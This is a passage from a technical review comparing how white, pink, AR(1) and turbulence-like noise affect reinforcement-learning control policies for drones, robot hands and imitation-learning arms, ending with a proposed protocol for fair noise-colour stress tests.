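| White noise added to the bias | Trained without noise | Trained with 0.1 m of noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
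| 0.8 m | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 1.3 m | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The definition of success probably explains part of this. A flight succeeds once the drone comes within 10 cm of the target. A bias of 15 cm on both axes shifts the apparent target by about 21 cm, so a drone that flies precisely to the apparent target and stops never succeeds. Noise makes the drone wander, which may carry it into the 10 cm circle. If the drone had to stay in the circle, the same noise might not help. Pink noise contains fast variation as well as slow, so it could also produce some of these crossings.

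### Two parts in one hand

Lasting errors also did more damage in a task that depends on fine alignment. Pei, Wu and colleagues trained a robot hand to join two objects it holds at the same time, such as a marker and its cap (*Assembling Two Parts in One Hand*, 2026). The policy has an LSTM, acts 15 times a second, and receives the hand's joint angles and an estimate of the two objects' positions. During training, the estimated positions had independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm at every step.

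Pei and colleagues tested the policies in simulation with zero-mean Gaussian noise of increasing size, and with their baseline noise plus a constant shift of increasing size. At 3 cm, the marker policy earned a reward of 963.7 under the zero-mean noise and 670.9 under the shift. A policy that used only the joint angles earned 338.0, so the faulty position estimates were still useful. On a task that involved inserting a syringe's plunger, large shifts reduced the reward below that of the policy without the camera's position estimates.

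If the shift was 3 cm on every axis and the baseline noise was 1 cm, as in training, the two disturbances were roughly equal in strength. The mean square per axis would be 10 cm² for the shift with baseline noise and 9 cm² for the zero-mean noise. If 3 cm was the total length of the shift, the shifted condition was weaker, which would make its greater harm more striking. However, part of the difference in harm may come from training, which included position errors that cancel over time but none that persist.

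In the real camera system, independent errors can become lasting ones before they reach the policy. Pei and colleagues smooth the estimated positions over successive video frames, which correlates the errors. When a finger hides an object and the tracker loses it, the software repeats the last accepted position for up to 120 frames. At 30 frames a second, the policy could act on an outdated position for four seconds, or 60 control steps. Neither white noise nor a shift that lasts the whole episode reproduces this kind of error.

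### Imitation policies that discount their readings

Training with noisy readings can teach a policy to rely on them less. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (Malili, 2026) examined whether this protects a policy from a lasting error. The experiments use two simulated tasks from robomimic, a collection of robot tasks with recorded human demonstrations. In Square, the robot fits a nut onto a peg, and in Can, it picks up a can and places it elsewhere. For each task, Malili trained policies on 200 demonstrations after adding independent Gaussian noise to the object's recorded position.

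The robot's own state also contains information about the object. A human demonstrator steers towards the can, so after a second or so the position of the gripper is a clue to where the can is. Malili calls this clue an anchor. Let $V$ be the variance of its error and $s^2$ the variance of the noise on the reading. A policy that gives the reading a weight $\alpha$ and the anchor the remaining $1-\alpha$ has an error variance of

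$$(1-\alpha)^2\,V + \alpha^2 s^2$$

which is smallest when

$$\alpha = \frac{V}{V+s^2}$$

If the reading changes by 10 mm while the robot's state stays the same, the policy's estimate of the object's position changes by $10\alpha$ mm.

The trained policies discounted their readings much more than a standard statistical model of the demonstrations predicted. On Square with 12 mm of noise, that model estimated the anchor's error at about 30 mm, which gives an $\alpha$ of 0.86. The diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random numbers, had an $\alpha$ of 0.23, as if the anchor's error were only 6.5 mm. But after Malili calculated $V$ from one trained policy, the formula predicted $\alpha$ well at other noise levels. Over ten predictions recorded in advance, the average error was 0.025, compared with 0.37 for the standard model.

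With an $\alpha$ of 0.23, a 10 mm error would shift the estimate by only 2.3 mm, but Malili measured $\alpha$ on states from human demonstrations, where a person who knew the true position had steered the robot. When the policy is in control, its own movements determine the gripper position that anchors the estimate, so the error can grow. The first reading pulls the gripper slightly towards the wrong place, the gripper's new position becomes evidence for that place, and the next reading pulls it further.

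This resembles the cart with $k = \alpha$. If the anchor always moves to the policy's latest estimate, the share of the offset that the policy has followed after $j$ readings is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^j$$

The policies take a new reading every 0.4 seconds, after executing eight actions. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the policy would follow 76 percent of the offset after two seconds, or five readings. Discounting each new reading slows this response but doesn't remove it. Until the gripper touches the object, a constant error of 10 mm gives the policy exactly the same inputs as an accurate reading of an object placed 10 mm away from where this one is.

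Malili tested this on 24 policies trained with noise, covering two tasks, two types of network (a diffusion policy and an ordinary feedforward network), three noise levels and two training runs of each combination. The reading had a constant error of 10 mm in either direction along each axis on which the object's position varied. Malili recorded the gripper's position when it first began to close, calculated how far this point moved per millimetre of error, and divided the result by the same figure for a policy trained without noise. This ratio, $\rho$, would equal $\alpha$ if the protection still applied and 1 if the policy followed the error completely.

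In all 24 policies, $\rho$ was larger than $\alpha$, and for 22 of them the whole 95 percent interval lay above $\alpha$. Malili had decided in advance that a test was meaningful only if the policy could perform the task and its $\alpha$ was far enough below 1 to tell the two predictions apart. Fifteen policies met both conditions. Eight of these followed the offset fully, which by the preset rule meant a $\rho$ of at least 0.80 and above $(1+\alpha)/2$. The other seven fell between following the offset fully and keeping their original protection, although for one of them the interval reached down to $\alpha$.

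Malili had predicted that all of the policies would follow the offset fully, but some followed it only partly, so the official verdict was mixed for both network types. When Malili moved the real object by 10 mm and left the readings correct, the feedforward policies' aim shifted almost exactly as much as it had under the false reading, with a correlation of 0.94 across 16 policies. The three that followed the offset only partly also followed the real object only 60 to 81 percent of the way, so they were sluggish in general rather than protected against sensor errors. Malili did not run this check on the diffusion policies, so four of them may have had some real protection.

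Two other predictions also had mixed results. In small samples with larger offsets (20 mm on Square and 40 mm on Can), noise-trained policies succeeded 0 to 20 percentage points more often than policies trained without noise. Malili had also expected the anchor to help average out fast noise, but policies trained without noise already gave substantial weight to readings from two to five queries earlier, probably because they execute actions in blocks. Each block moves the gripper only part of the way, so the final position depends on several readings, whose errors partly cancel.

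Training with noise also made diffusion policies less successful on Can when readings were perfect. They succeeded in 100 percent of episodes after training without noise, 88 percent after training with 6 mm of noise, 65 percent with 12 mm and 22 percent with 24 mm. Even under 12 mm of independent noise, the fast kind used in training, no noise-trained diffusion policy beat the ones trained without noise on average. Noise training did help the feedforward policies on Square, by 17 to 30 points.

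### AR(1) noise in the robomimic training data

Malili also trained diffusion policies on Square with AR(1) noise of the same standard deviation, 12 mm. The noise had a correlation of 0.78 between consecutive steps, which gives a correlation time of 0.2 seconds. Some policies received only the latest reading, and others received the last two or four.

These conditions test the averaging argument directly. With $n$ independent readings, the noise variance in the formula for $\alpha$ becomes $s^2/n$, so the policy should trust its readings more. With correlated readings it should become $s^2/n_{\text{eff}}$, and four readings with a correlation of 0.78 are worth only 1.4. The predictions below take $V$ from the single-reading policy in the same column:

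| Readings | Independent noise, measured $\alpha$ | Predicted | AR(1) noise, measured $\alpha$ | Predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.19 | – | 0.27 | – |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

The agreement is good for independent noise and weaker for AR(1) noise. Going from one reading to four raised $\alpha$ by 0.30 under independent noise and by 0.13 under AR(1) noise. The policies evidently learned that correlated readings add less information. A policy that receives one reading at a time should discount both kinds of noise equally, so the difference in the first row is not yet explained.

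The AR(1) noise was present only in the training data. Malili did not run the finished policies under it, so the study does not show whether correlated noise causes more failures than independent noise. Such a test might show little difference at this correlation time, because the policies use one reading in eight and the correlation of this AR(1) noise falls to 0.14 over eight steps. In a 400-step episode, pink noise would still have a correlation of about 0.35 over the same interval, so the errors in the readings the policies use would cancel less well.

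The closed-loop tests don't fairly compare independent noise with the offset. The noise was 12 mm and the offset 10 mm, and Malili measured success under the noise but the gripper's aim under the offset. The results also come from simulation, with two training runs per configuration and 30 to 60 episodes per policy.

### Which kinds of memory help

If earlier readings are useful, the design of a policy's memory should matter. In *When Sensors Fail*, Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues (2026) trained PPO policies on four simulated walking and running robots whose sensors kept cutting out. A failed sensor read zero, and an extra input indicated which sensors had failed. About 60 percent of the sensors worked at any moment.

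A Transformer, which can look up any observation in a window of recent ones, had the highest median return on all four robots. A recurrent memory compresses the past into a state that changes at every step. Most policies with this kind of memory did little better than a policy without memory, and often did very poorly in more episodes. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues suggest that gaps in the input disrupt a recurrent memory, but that a Transformer can skip them. With all sensors working, the policy without memory was often the best.

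Memory does not always favour the Transformer, or rather, this experiment does not establish that it would against drift. Pei and colleagues found that their LSTM outperformed a feedforward network with eight past observations, but they did not test a Transformer. And although the subtitle of *When Sensors Fail* mentions "sensor drift", its failures were very brief. Sensors failed in groups, with a probability of 0.55 per step for a working group to fail and 0.90 for a failed group to recover. An outage therefore lasted 1.1 steps on average. For a process with two states, the correlation between neighbouring steps is one minus the sum of the two probabilities:

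$$1 - 0.55 - 0.90 = -0.45$$

The correlation is negative, so a group that has just failed is more likely than usual to work at the next step, whereas a drifting sensor's error tends to persist. The readings to ignore were also labelled for the policies, but a drifting sensor's readings have no such label.

The paper's mathematical result, an upper bound on the reward that a policy loses through sensor failures, is more relevant. The bound on the average loss depends on the share of time that each sensor is down. The length of each outage affects only the term for deviations from the average. Two failure patterns with equal downtime therefore have the same bound on average loss, but the one with longer outages allows worse bad episodes. The actual average losses could still differ, since these are upper limits. Still, the result is a reason to report the number of failed episodes as well as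 average returns.

### The collapse under AR(1) noise

The largest losses under correlated sensor noise come from Mysore (2026), who trained policies with AR(1) noise on all observations in six simulated tasks. HalfCheetah policies trained with SAC scored 8,920 at baseline and −42 when the noise had a correlation of 0.9. CartPole policies trained with PPO fell from 500 to 53. Losses were statistically significant in 13 of 16 combinations of task and algorithm.

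These numbers are weak evidence about the effect of correlation, because the strength of the noise changed too. Mysore left out the scaling that keeps the variance of AR(1) noise constant, and gave the fresh draw $\varepsilon_t$ a variance of 1 at every setting. The marginal variance is therefore $1/(1-\varphi^2)$, which rises from 1 at $\varphi = 0$ to 5.3 at $\varphi = 0.9$. Mysore acknowledges this and leaves a comparison at equal variance to future work.

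The baseline may differ even more. By the formula, $\varphi = 0$ gives white noise with a standard deviation of 1, yet Mysore calls this condition clean, and the CartPole score suggests that it had no noise. A CartPole episode ends when the pole leans by more than 12 degrees (0.21 radians), so white noise with a standard deviation of 1 radian would swamp the angle reading. A perfect score of 500 under such noise is hard to believe, especially since Mysore (2025), in *Quantifying First-Order Markov Violations in Noisy Reinforcement Learning*, had found that white noise with a variance of 1 clearly impaired PPO on CartPole when it affected the pole's angle or velocity. If the baseline had no noise, the fall from 8,920 to −42 shows the effect of strong correlated noise compared with no noise.

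The noise was also present throughout training, so a low score may mean that the algorithm never learned to run. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites Glossop and colleagues' finding that observation noise does far more harm during training than the same noise does in testing. Its own experiments are consistent with this, since mild observation noise in training badly impaired SAC on two difficult walking and running tasks. A policy trained without noise may or may not cope much better with Mysore's noise.

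Mysore trained some policies without noise and added the AR(1) noise to recordings of their observations afterwards, so the policies never acted on the noisy readings. This was done to test a score for non-Markovian observations, which measures how much two earlier observations improve a prediction of the next one. The score rose with the noise's correlation in 7 of the 16 combinations and fell in 8, apparently because the first stage of the method sometimes absorbed the noise pattern that the second stage was supposed to detect. The 2025 study, which used a different version of the score, found that white noise could reduce rewards sharply while the score stayed near zero. Whether observations look Markovian is therefore a poor guide to how much harm the noise does.

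Other tests with correlated sensor noise fix in advance how much the noise harms the agent. *DEEDEE* (2025), a paper on detecting unusual conditions, uses benchmarks that add autoregressive noise to an agent's observations. The benchmarks define light, medium and strong noise as the levels that reduce the agent's reward by 1, 25 and 50 percent. This makes sense for testing a detector, but it means the benchmarks can't be used to compare how harmful different noises are.

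No published study appears to have run the same fixed policy under white and pink observation noise of equal variance, or even under white and AR(1) noise.

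## Correlated noise on actions and forces

Noise on an action or a force moves the machine itself, so the policy has a real error to correct. Researchers have compared noise colours on actions many times, but mostly during training, when the noise helps a policy discover better actions. Many learning algorithms choose each training action as

$$a_t = \mu_t + \sigma_t\,\varepsilon_t$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the policy's mean action, $\sigma_t$ sets the size of the variation, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise with a variance of 1, usually white. Replacing white noise with pink noise of the same variance resembles a matched stress test, except that the policy changes during training and often learns $\sigma_t$ too, so the noise can end up stronger with one colour than with the other.

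### Why white action noise cancels

If a robot's actions set its velocity, its position is the sum of its past actions, and independent actions mostly cancel out. After $n$ steps of white noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the robot is typically $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ from its starting point along each axis, or $7\sigma$ after 50 steps. For pink noise with the same standard deviation in a 1,000-step episode, the average over 50 steps has a standard deviation of $0.63\sigma$, so the robot typically moves $50 \times 0.63\sigma \approx 32\sigma$.

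*Fade to... Red?* measured the effect on a simulated Fetch robot arm. Noise alone drove the arm for 100 episodes of 50 steps with each colour. The gripper's maximum distance from its starting point averaged 24.5 cm with white noise, 47.0 cm with pink and 61.4 cm with red. Pink noise therefore moved the gripper about twice as far as white noise, whereas the calculation gave a factor of 4.5. The arm's limited reach may explain part of the difference, and so may the noise generator, which kept the spectrum flat below one cycle per episode in the training runs. That cut-off alone would lower the calculated factor to about 2.4.

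Correlated noise also moves the arm more smoothly. The study measured jerk as the average of $(a_t - 2a_{t-1} + a_{t-2})^2$, which for white noise is six times the variance of the action. Jerk fell from 2.35 with white noise to 0.12 with red. On real hardware, white action noise therefore also tests how well the motors and joints withstand vibration, while red noise of the same variance barely does.

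### Which colour helps a policy learn

*Pink Noise Is All You Need* made pink noise popular for exploration in 2023. In its experiments with SAC and MPO, two algorithms that can learn from stored experience, pink noise clearly outperformed white noise and Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise on a wide range of tasks. According to *Fade to... Red?*, it also did about as well as choosing the best colour separately for each task. Pink noise is a compromise between white noise, which explores too close to the current policy, and red noise, which can push a robot against the edges of its workspace.

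PPO, the algorithm behind many of the policies in robustness tests, performed best on average when trained with noise halfway between white and pink (an exponent of 0.5). In *Colored Noise in PPO*, Hollenstein, Martius and Piater (2023) trained policies on 16 tasks with eight noise exponents from −1 to 2. They also varied how many copies of the simulation ran in parallel and repeated every combination 20 times, for 20,480 training runs in total. The 0.5 exponent did about as well as the best colour on 11 of the 16 tasks, compared with eight for white noise and seven for pink.

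Hollenstein and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because PPO assumes its training data come from the states the current policy would visit, and strongly correlated noise takes the machine to other states. In line with this, more strongly correlated noise worked better when PPO collected more data before each update.

The best noise colour also depended on the task. In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, an exponent of 1.25 worked best. For balancing a pole that starts near upright, white noise was best, and both pink noise and noise with an exponent of 0.5 were significantly worse. Long pushes help a car leave a valley, but they may topple a pole before the policy has learned to balance it. The experiment did not test this explanation.

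*Fade to... Red?* compared 49 ways of changing the noise colour during training, including seven that kept it constant. It used SAC on three tasks with the Fetch arm and one with a robot hand, with 30 training runs per task and method. The table compares three constant colours. The learning scores combine all four tasks and are in standard deviations of the white-noise runs:

| Exploration noise | Learning speed | Final success | Jerk relative to white |
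| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pink | +0.35 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Red | +0.26 | −0.03 | 0.32 |

Red noise was statistically tied with the best methods in learning speed and final success, and no method explored more smoothly. The paper therefore recommends red noise, or a gradual change towards it, for learning on robots. The gain in learning speed came mostly from one easy task, moving the gripper to a target. On a task that required picking up a block, 15 of the 48 coloured-noise schedules learned significantly more slowly than white noise. This may be because correlated noise can hold the gripper open or closed for long periods, which makes it harder to discover how to grasp.

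Episodes lasted only 50 or 100 steps, and the cut-off kept red noise from becoming almost constant within an episode. Pink noise may still be better for longer tasks. López and colleagues, who used infant-like noise, also concluded that the best colour depends on how much exploration a task needs.

### From exploration to stress tests

Correlated action noise pushes the system into states that it rarely reaches under white noise, which is a good reason to include it in a stress test. But a policy may handle those states well. The car in the valley, for example, has to move far from its start to succeed.

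The Fetch demonstration also had no controller to bring the arm back. In the cart example from the section on feedback loops, action noise acts exactly like a push, so feedback can shrink or even reverse the difference between the effects of pink and white noise.

The success rates in *Fade to... Red?* say nothing about resistance to noise, because the evaluation switched the noise off.

Exploration can, however, affect how well a policy later resists noise. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) describes policies for a pendulum and a one-legged hopping robot that trained without outside noise and with different rewards for acting randomly. In testing, each policy took its most likely action with uniform noise added, and the measure of robustness was how often it stayed within its limits over 100 episodes. Policies trained with a larger reward for randomness were more robust but earned lower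 returns. They had learned to avoid states in which many of the possible actions lead to failure.

A policy that explored with pink or red noise has already had to recover from long pushes, so it may be better prepared for pink action noise than one that explored with white noise.

Motor limits complicate action-noise tests further. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) reports tests of trained policies on six walking and running tasks, with Gaussian action noise at six standard deviations from 0.05 to 0.30. Suppose a test at the highest level clips actions to a maximum of 1, as in *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning*. When the policy commands full power, the average action is then only

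$$1 - \frac{0.30}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.88$$

Zero-mean white noise acts partly like a persistent loss of motor strength. Pink noise causes the same average loss, but the motor has almost full power for long periods and is much weaker during others.

### Dryden and von Kármán turbulence

Tests with wind put correlated noise on the forces. Aircraft engineers usually simulate turbulence with one of two models, named after the aerodynamicists Hugh Dryden and Theodore von Kármán. Both treat the fluctuations of the wind as Gaussian noise with a fixed spectrum. For the component along the wind, with turbulence of length scale $L$ passing the drone at speed $V$, the spectra are

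$$S_{\text{Dryden}}(f) \propto \frac{1}{1+(2\pi f L/V)^2}, \qquad S_{\text{von Kármán}}(f) \propto \frac{1}{\big[1+(1.339 \cdot 2\pi f L/V)^2\big]^{5/6}}$$

Both spectra are flat at low frequencies. At high frequencies, the Dryden spectrum falls as $1/f^2$ and the von Kármán spectrum as $1/f^{5/3}$, which is closer to real turbulence. The formulas for the sideways and vertical components differ slightly but have the same high-frequency slopes.

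The Dryden formula for this component is the spectrum of Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise with correlation time $L/V$, so simulators can generate it by passing white noise through a simple filter. Huang used a length scale of 10 metres. In a wind of 8 m/s, that gives a correlation time of 1.25 seconds, or $\varphi = 0.974$ for AR(1) noise at 30 steps a second.

Neither model produces pink noise. The Dryden spectrum has a slope of exactly −1 only at 0.13 Hz, where it passes from the flat part to the steep part. The following table compares the models with white and pink noise for these values. Pink noise comes from the Fourier method with a 20-second episode:

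| Disturbance | Exponent at high frequencies | Power up to 1 Hz |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White noise | 0 | 7% |
| Pink noise | 1 | 57% |
| Von Kármán turbulence | 5/3 | 85% |
| Dryden turbulence | 2 | 92% |

Turbulence has even more of its power in slow variation than pink noise does. If slow variation makes policies fail, turbulence should expose the problem at least as clearly as pink noise.

### Five winds for one racing drone

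Huang trained PPO policies in five wind conditions and tested each policy in all of them. They were still air, isolated gusts, von Kármán turbulence, turbulence with added vortices and gust fronts, and a fluid simulation of the lower atmosphere. A gust rises and falls smoothly, following one period of a cosine:

$$w_g(s) = \frac{w_m}{2}\Big[1 - \cos\frac{2\pi s}{d_m}\Big]$$

Here $s$ is the distance travelled into the gust, $w_m$ its peak speed and $d_m$ its length. Each training wind had five training runs, and each resulting policy flew ten episodes per test wind. The table gives the percentage of the 50 episodes that ended in a crash, with a wind speed of 8 m/s in the windy tests:

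| Training wind | Still air | Gusts | Turbulence | Vortices | Fluid simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Still air | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Gusts | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Turbulence | 8 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 14 |
| Vortices | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fluid simulation | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The average position error stayed between 0.29 and 0.33 metres in all 25 combinations. Huang concludes that training with simple gusts ranked first in every test. The crash rates do not quite support this, since policies trained with vortices crashed less often in three of the five columns. The difference is a single crash in each column, so the two kinds of training are effectively tied. But gust training requires much less computation than a fluid simulation and seems to have been just as useful.

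These results are evidence against a general weakness to slow disturbances. Policies trained in still air crashed in only 3 to 5 of 50 episodes under each wind condition. Training in turbulence did not protect against it, and the policies trained that way crashed most often, in 22 of their 250 episodes, compared with 18 for those trained in still air. Each row covers only five training runs, so one or two poor policies could account for many of the 22 crashes.

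The experiment is less informative about pink noise than the similar crash rates suggest, because none of the winds was white noise and the fluctuations were only a small part of the wind. Near the hovering height, the fluid simulation had a mean wind of 5.1 m/s and a standard deviation of 1.15 m/s along the wind, so the steady part made up 95 percent of the mean square. The von Kármán turbulence also had a steady wind added, so the tests largely compared winds with similar steady parts but different fluctuations.

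The fluctuations also differed in variance. The von Kármán turbulence had a standard deviation of 0.8 m/s at its nominal setting, and the fluid simulation's variance was about twice as large. Crash rates still hardly rose, which strengthens the case that the racing drone tolerates wind, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the wind's time structure from that of its strength.

Fifty episodes per test may also have been too few to reveal small differences. Even if none of the 50 ended in a crash, the true crash rate could be as high as about 6 percent.

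The position error could also hide a moderate effect, because it was already about 0.3 metres without wind. If wind added an independent error of 10 centimetres, the total would rise only to

$$\sqrt{0.30^2 + 0.10^2} \approx 0.316 \text{ metres}$$

A geometric controller, a conventional method that calculates the required thrust and tilt directly from the errors, was far more accurate. It never crashed on the racing drone, and its error in wind was 0.14 to 0.16 metres.

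### Spare control authority

A drone's control authority is the force it can apply to oppose a disturbance. The racing drone can produce 4.17 times the thrust it needs to hover. It needs to tilt only about 3 degrees to resist the 0.5 m/s² acceleration from an 8 m/s wind. None of the learned policies reached the thrust limit in any of 6,750 episodes, even in winds of 12 m/s.

Persistence should matter more when a drone runs out of thrust. Suppose a disturbance exceeds what the motors can oppose by 1 m/s², and the drone starts at rest. After $T$ seconds, it has moved

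$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1\ \text{m/s}^2 \times T^2$$

If the force exceeds the drone's spare thrust for one control step, a thirtieth of a second, the drone moves about half a millimetre, and the controller can then start to recover. If the excess lasts one second, the drone moves half a metre. Pink noise is more likely than white noise of equal variance to stay above the limit for that long. Tests in which the drone always has thrust to spare cannot reveal this kind of failure.

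Huang repeated the experiment with a 27-gram drone, which has much less margin than the racing drone. Its maximum thrust is 2.25 times its hovering thrust, and it must tilt about 39 degrees in an 8 m/s wind. A tilt above 60 degrees counts as a crash. In von Kármán turbulence at 8 m/s, crash rates ranged from 36 percent for policies trained in still air to 58 percent for those trained with vortices. Huang reports that gust training was again the best, which is hard to reconcile with still-air training having the lowest crash rate. The training wind made a larger difference than on the racing drone, but these figures come from a single test wind, so they do not show how the type of test wind affected failures.

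Huang attributes the limits of robustness to control authority, but the results for the 27-gram drone suggest that the learned policies also used the available thrust poorly. In the same 8 m/s turbulence, the geometric controller crashed in only 0 to 10 percent of episodes, so the drone evidently had enough thrust to survive most of these flights. At 12 m/s, which exceeds the drone's top speed, all controllers failed.

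A drone with ample control authority can still crash in wind if its controller is poorly tuned. Huang flew the racing drone with a PID controller, which responds to the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. The controller's settings came from the much lighter drone. The racing drone never crashed in still air, but it crashed in every episode with wind, typically 0.2 seconds, or six control steps, after take-off. Turbulence with a correlation time of a second or more changes little in that time. The poor tuning and a sudden push together caused the crashes, so the time structure of the wind was probably irrelevant.

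### Policies that estimate the wind

A lasting disturbance gives a controller time to identify it. Al Tasim and Sun simulated a 2.59 kg drone in von Kármán turbulence and used a neural network to estimate the mean wind from the drone's motion and motor commands, without a wind sensor. The network's accuracy in level flight depended on averages of these signals over the last 10 and 30 seconds, which removed the gusts and left the effect of the steady wind. Averaged over a flight, the estimate was typically within 0.4 m/s of the true wind.

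A PPO policy received this estimate and added corrections to the thrust and torques of a conventional controller. Al Tasim and Sun flew the conventional controller and the policy through the same recorded winds, sensor errors and flight paths. They also tested the same policy with its two wind inputs set to zero. The table gives the mean position error in metres for 45 flights at each wind speed:

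| Wind speed | Conventional controller | Policy, wind inputs set to zero | Policy with wind estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 m/s | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 8 m/s | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| 12 m/s | 2.74 | 1.68 | 1.03 |

Over all 225 level flights, the policy with the wind estimate reduced the error by 48 percent, and the estimate accounted for nearly half of that reduction. That share may overstate the estimate's value, because a zero indicates still air and is therefore a misleading input for a policy that trained with estimates. A policy trained without the estimate might have had a smaller error than the middle column shows.

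The estimate would help little against white force noise, which is unpredictable, so this kind of policy may cope better with correlated noise. Al Tasim and Sun did not test white noise. Their turbulence fluctuated by at most a quarter of the wind speed, so the steady part again made up most of the mean square.

In winds of 13 to 15 m/s, stronger than any in training, the conventional controller's mean error over 90 flights was 5.19 metres, compared with 1.30 for the policy, and its error reached 47 metres in the worst flight. Al Tasim and Sun attribute these failures to the controller's lack of integral action and its tilt limit of 35 degrees. Given the drone's mass and drag, that tilt can balance an airspeed of about 28 m/s. The simulator caps the mean wind at 20 m/s, so the drone would exceed that airspeed only when gusts and its own speed into the wind made up the difference. This is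 consistent with the controller doing worst on the flight pattern with long straight legs into the wind.

The policy's corrections were added to the conventional controller's output, so the policy may have had more control authority as well as better information. The strong-wind flights do not separate the effects of these two advantages.

### Real fans and a generous failure limit

In *GustPilot*, Habel, Khan and colleagues (2026) flew a 50-gram drone through gates in wind from fans. A learned policy chose the velocity, and a low-level controller turned it into motor commands. Training included Ornstein–Uhlenbeck turbulence with correlation times between 0.08 and 0.40 seconds, steady jets of air and occasional gusts. Across 80 experiments in conditions from still air to moving fans, the average success rate was 94.6 percent with one low-level controller and 36.0 percent with another, a PID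 controller.

The better controller compares the measured acceleration with the desired one and corrects the difference. It first filters the measured acceleration at 6 Hz to reduce sensor noise, so it responds best to disturbances slower than that. White force noise at 50 steps a second would have about three quarters of its power above 6 Hz, so a test with it might have shown a much smaller advantage than the test with fans did. Habel and colleagues did not test this prediction, because they compared controllers rather than kinds of noise.

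A test with correlated wind can also miss failures if its failure limit is too generous. In *A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025) increased Dryden gusts from 0 to 5 m/s over 100 trials with three conventional controllers. All three had a 100 percent success rate throughout, although their errors grew. A flight counted as a failure only if the drone strayed more than 5 metres from its path, even though the typical error without wind was below 0.1 metres. The suite can also apply constant forces and automatically strengthen a disturbance until a controller fails, which would make it convenient for comparing noise colours.

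### Fixed policies under matched noise

None of these studies ran the same trained policy under white and coloured noise of equal variance, on either its actions or the forces, and no other published study appears to have done so. Nylöf and colleagues say it is unclear whether conventional linear controllers that are robust to independent noise are protected enough against correlated noise. Hollenstein and colleagues compare noise colours for a fixed policy in their linear analysis, but they examine the expected cost, not the failure rate of a neural network.

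*Learning-based control of a single-DOF Aero system* (2026) does test a fixed policy under a disturbance that varies smoothly. The policy adds a learned correction to a conventional controller for a machine that moves about one axis. In 100 simulations, the tester applied a new disturbance to the machine without retraining the policy:

$$d(t) = A\,[\sin\omega t + \cos\omega t + 0.2\,\sin\omega t\,\cos\omega t]$$

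The amplitude $A$ and frequency $\omega$ varied at random between simulations. The machine still followed its target well on average, and the learned correction reproduced the rhythm of the disturbance. This is another case in which a policy handled a persistent disturbance, but the disturbance was unusually regular. The first two terms combine into a single wave, and the third adds a weak wave at twice the frequency, with only 0.5 percent of the power. Pink noise would disturb the machine at many frequencies, so the policy could not cancel it by following one rhythm.

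## How to compare pink and white noise fairly

A fair comparison exposes a policy to the same disturbance values in different orders and changes nothing else. In simulation, a tester can set it up in six steps:

1. Freeze the policy, so that it cannot learn during the test.
2. Choose one entry point: the observation, the action or a force. With wind, match the variance of the force on the machine instead of the wind speed.
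3. Write down what counts as a failure and how long an episode lasts before running anything.
4. Generate noise with exponents β of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, all with the same marginal variance.
5. Repeat at several amplitudes, from one that is harmless to one that makes nearly every episode fail.
6. Start the episodes of every condition from the same states, and count the failed ones.

Neither colour causes failures at the lowest amplitude and both always do at the highest, so any difference has to appear in between. A convenient way to compare them is by the amplitude at which half of the episodes fail. For example, the sluggish cart from the section on feedback loops reaches the same spread of errors under pink noise at about a third of the white-noise amplitude.

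### Shuffling the pink noise

The best control for pink noise is the same pink noise in random order. The tester generates a sequence for a whole episode, then randomly shuffles its values across time steps. In every episode, the shuffled copy has the same mean, variance and histogram as the original, but not the original's correlation over time.

Statisticians call such copies random-shuffle surrogates and use them to test whether a recording is more than uncorrelated noise. *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) describes them as the first of three standard kinds of surrogate. *Local Analysis of Dissipative Dynamical Systems* credits Theiler and colleagues (1992) with the idea of keeping the recorded values instead of assuming a distribution.

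Shuffling works because independent draws from one distribution are equally likely to arrive in any order. *Constrained surrogates for arbitrary families of continuous probability distributions* (2026) notes that shuffling is of limited use for other questions. In a stress test, a difference in results between pink noise and its shuffled copies shows that order matters, but not which time scale is responsible. To find out, the tester can shuffle one-second blocks instead of single values. This preserves the correlation within each block and destroys most of the correlation over longer times. If the disturbance has several components, such as forces along three axes, they all need the same rearrangement.

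Shuffling a pink noise episode keeps its offset, which can typically be $0.47\sigma$ in a 20-second episode cut from a longer sequence. The shuffled copy is therefore white noise around a constant error, which may degrade a policy's performance much more than ordinary white noise does. If a third condition uses fresh white noise with the same marginal variance, these effects can be separated. Any difference between pink and shuffled noise comes from order, while any difference between shuffled and fresh white noise comes from offsets or from the larger variation in strength between pink episodes.

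Ecologists have used a method called spectral mimicry, which works in the opposite direction. It reorders white Gaussian values so that the largest falls where a separate coloured sequence has its largest value, the second largest where that sequence has its second largest, and so on. The result has the values of white noise in nearly the order of coloured noise. *Confounding Environmental Colour and Distribution Shape Leads to Underestimation* used this method to check earlier predictions that very red noise makes extinction less likely for populations that return smoothly to equilibrium. With normally distributed values, this apparent benefit disappeared for 1/f noise and became small for AR(1) noise.

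In a policy test, mimicry would keep the strength of the noise almost constant from episode to episode. That makes the comparison cleaner but leaves out the episodes with unusually strong noise that pink noise produces. Running both controls would show whether those episodes matter.

### Sharing random draws

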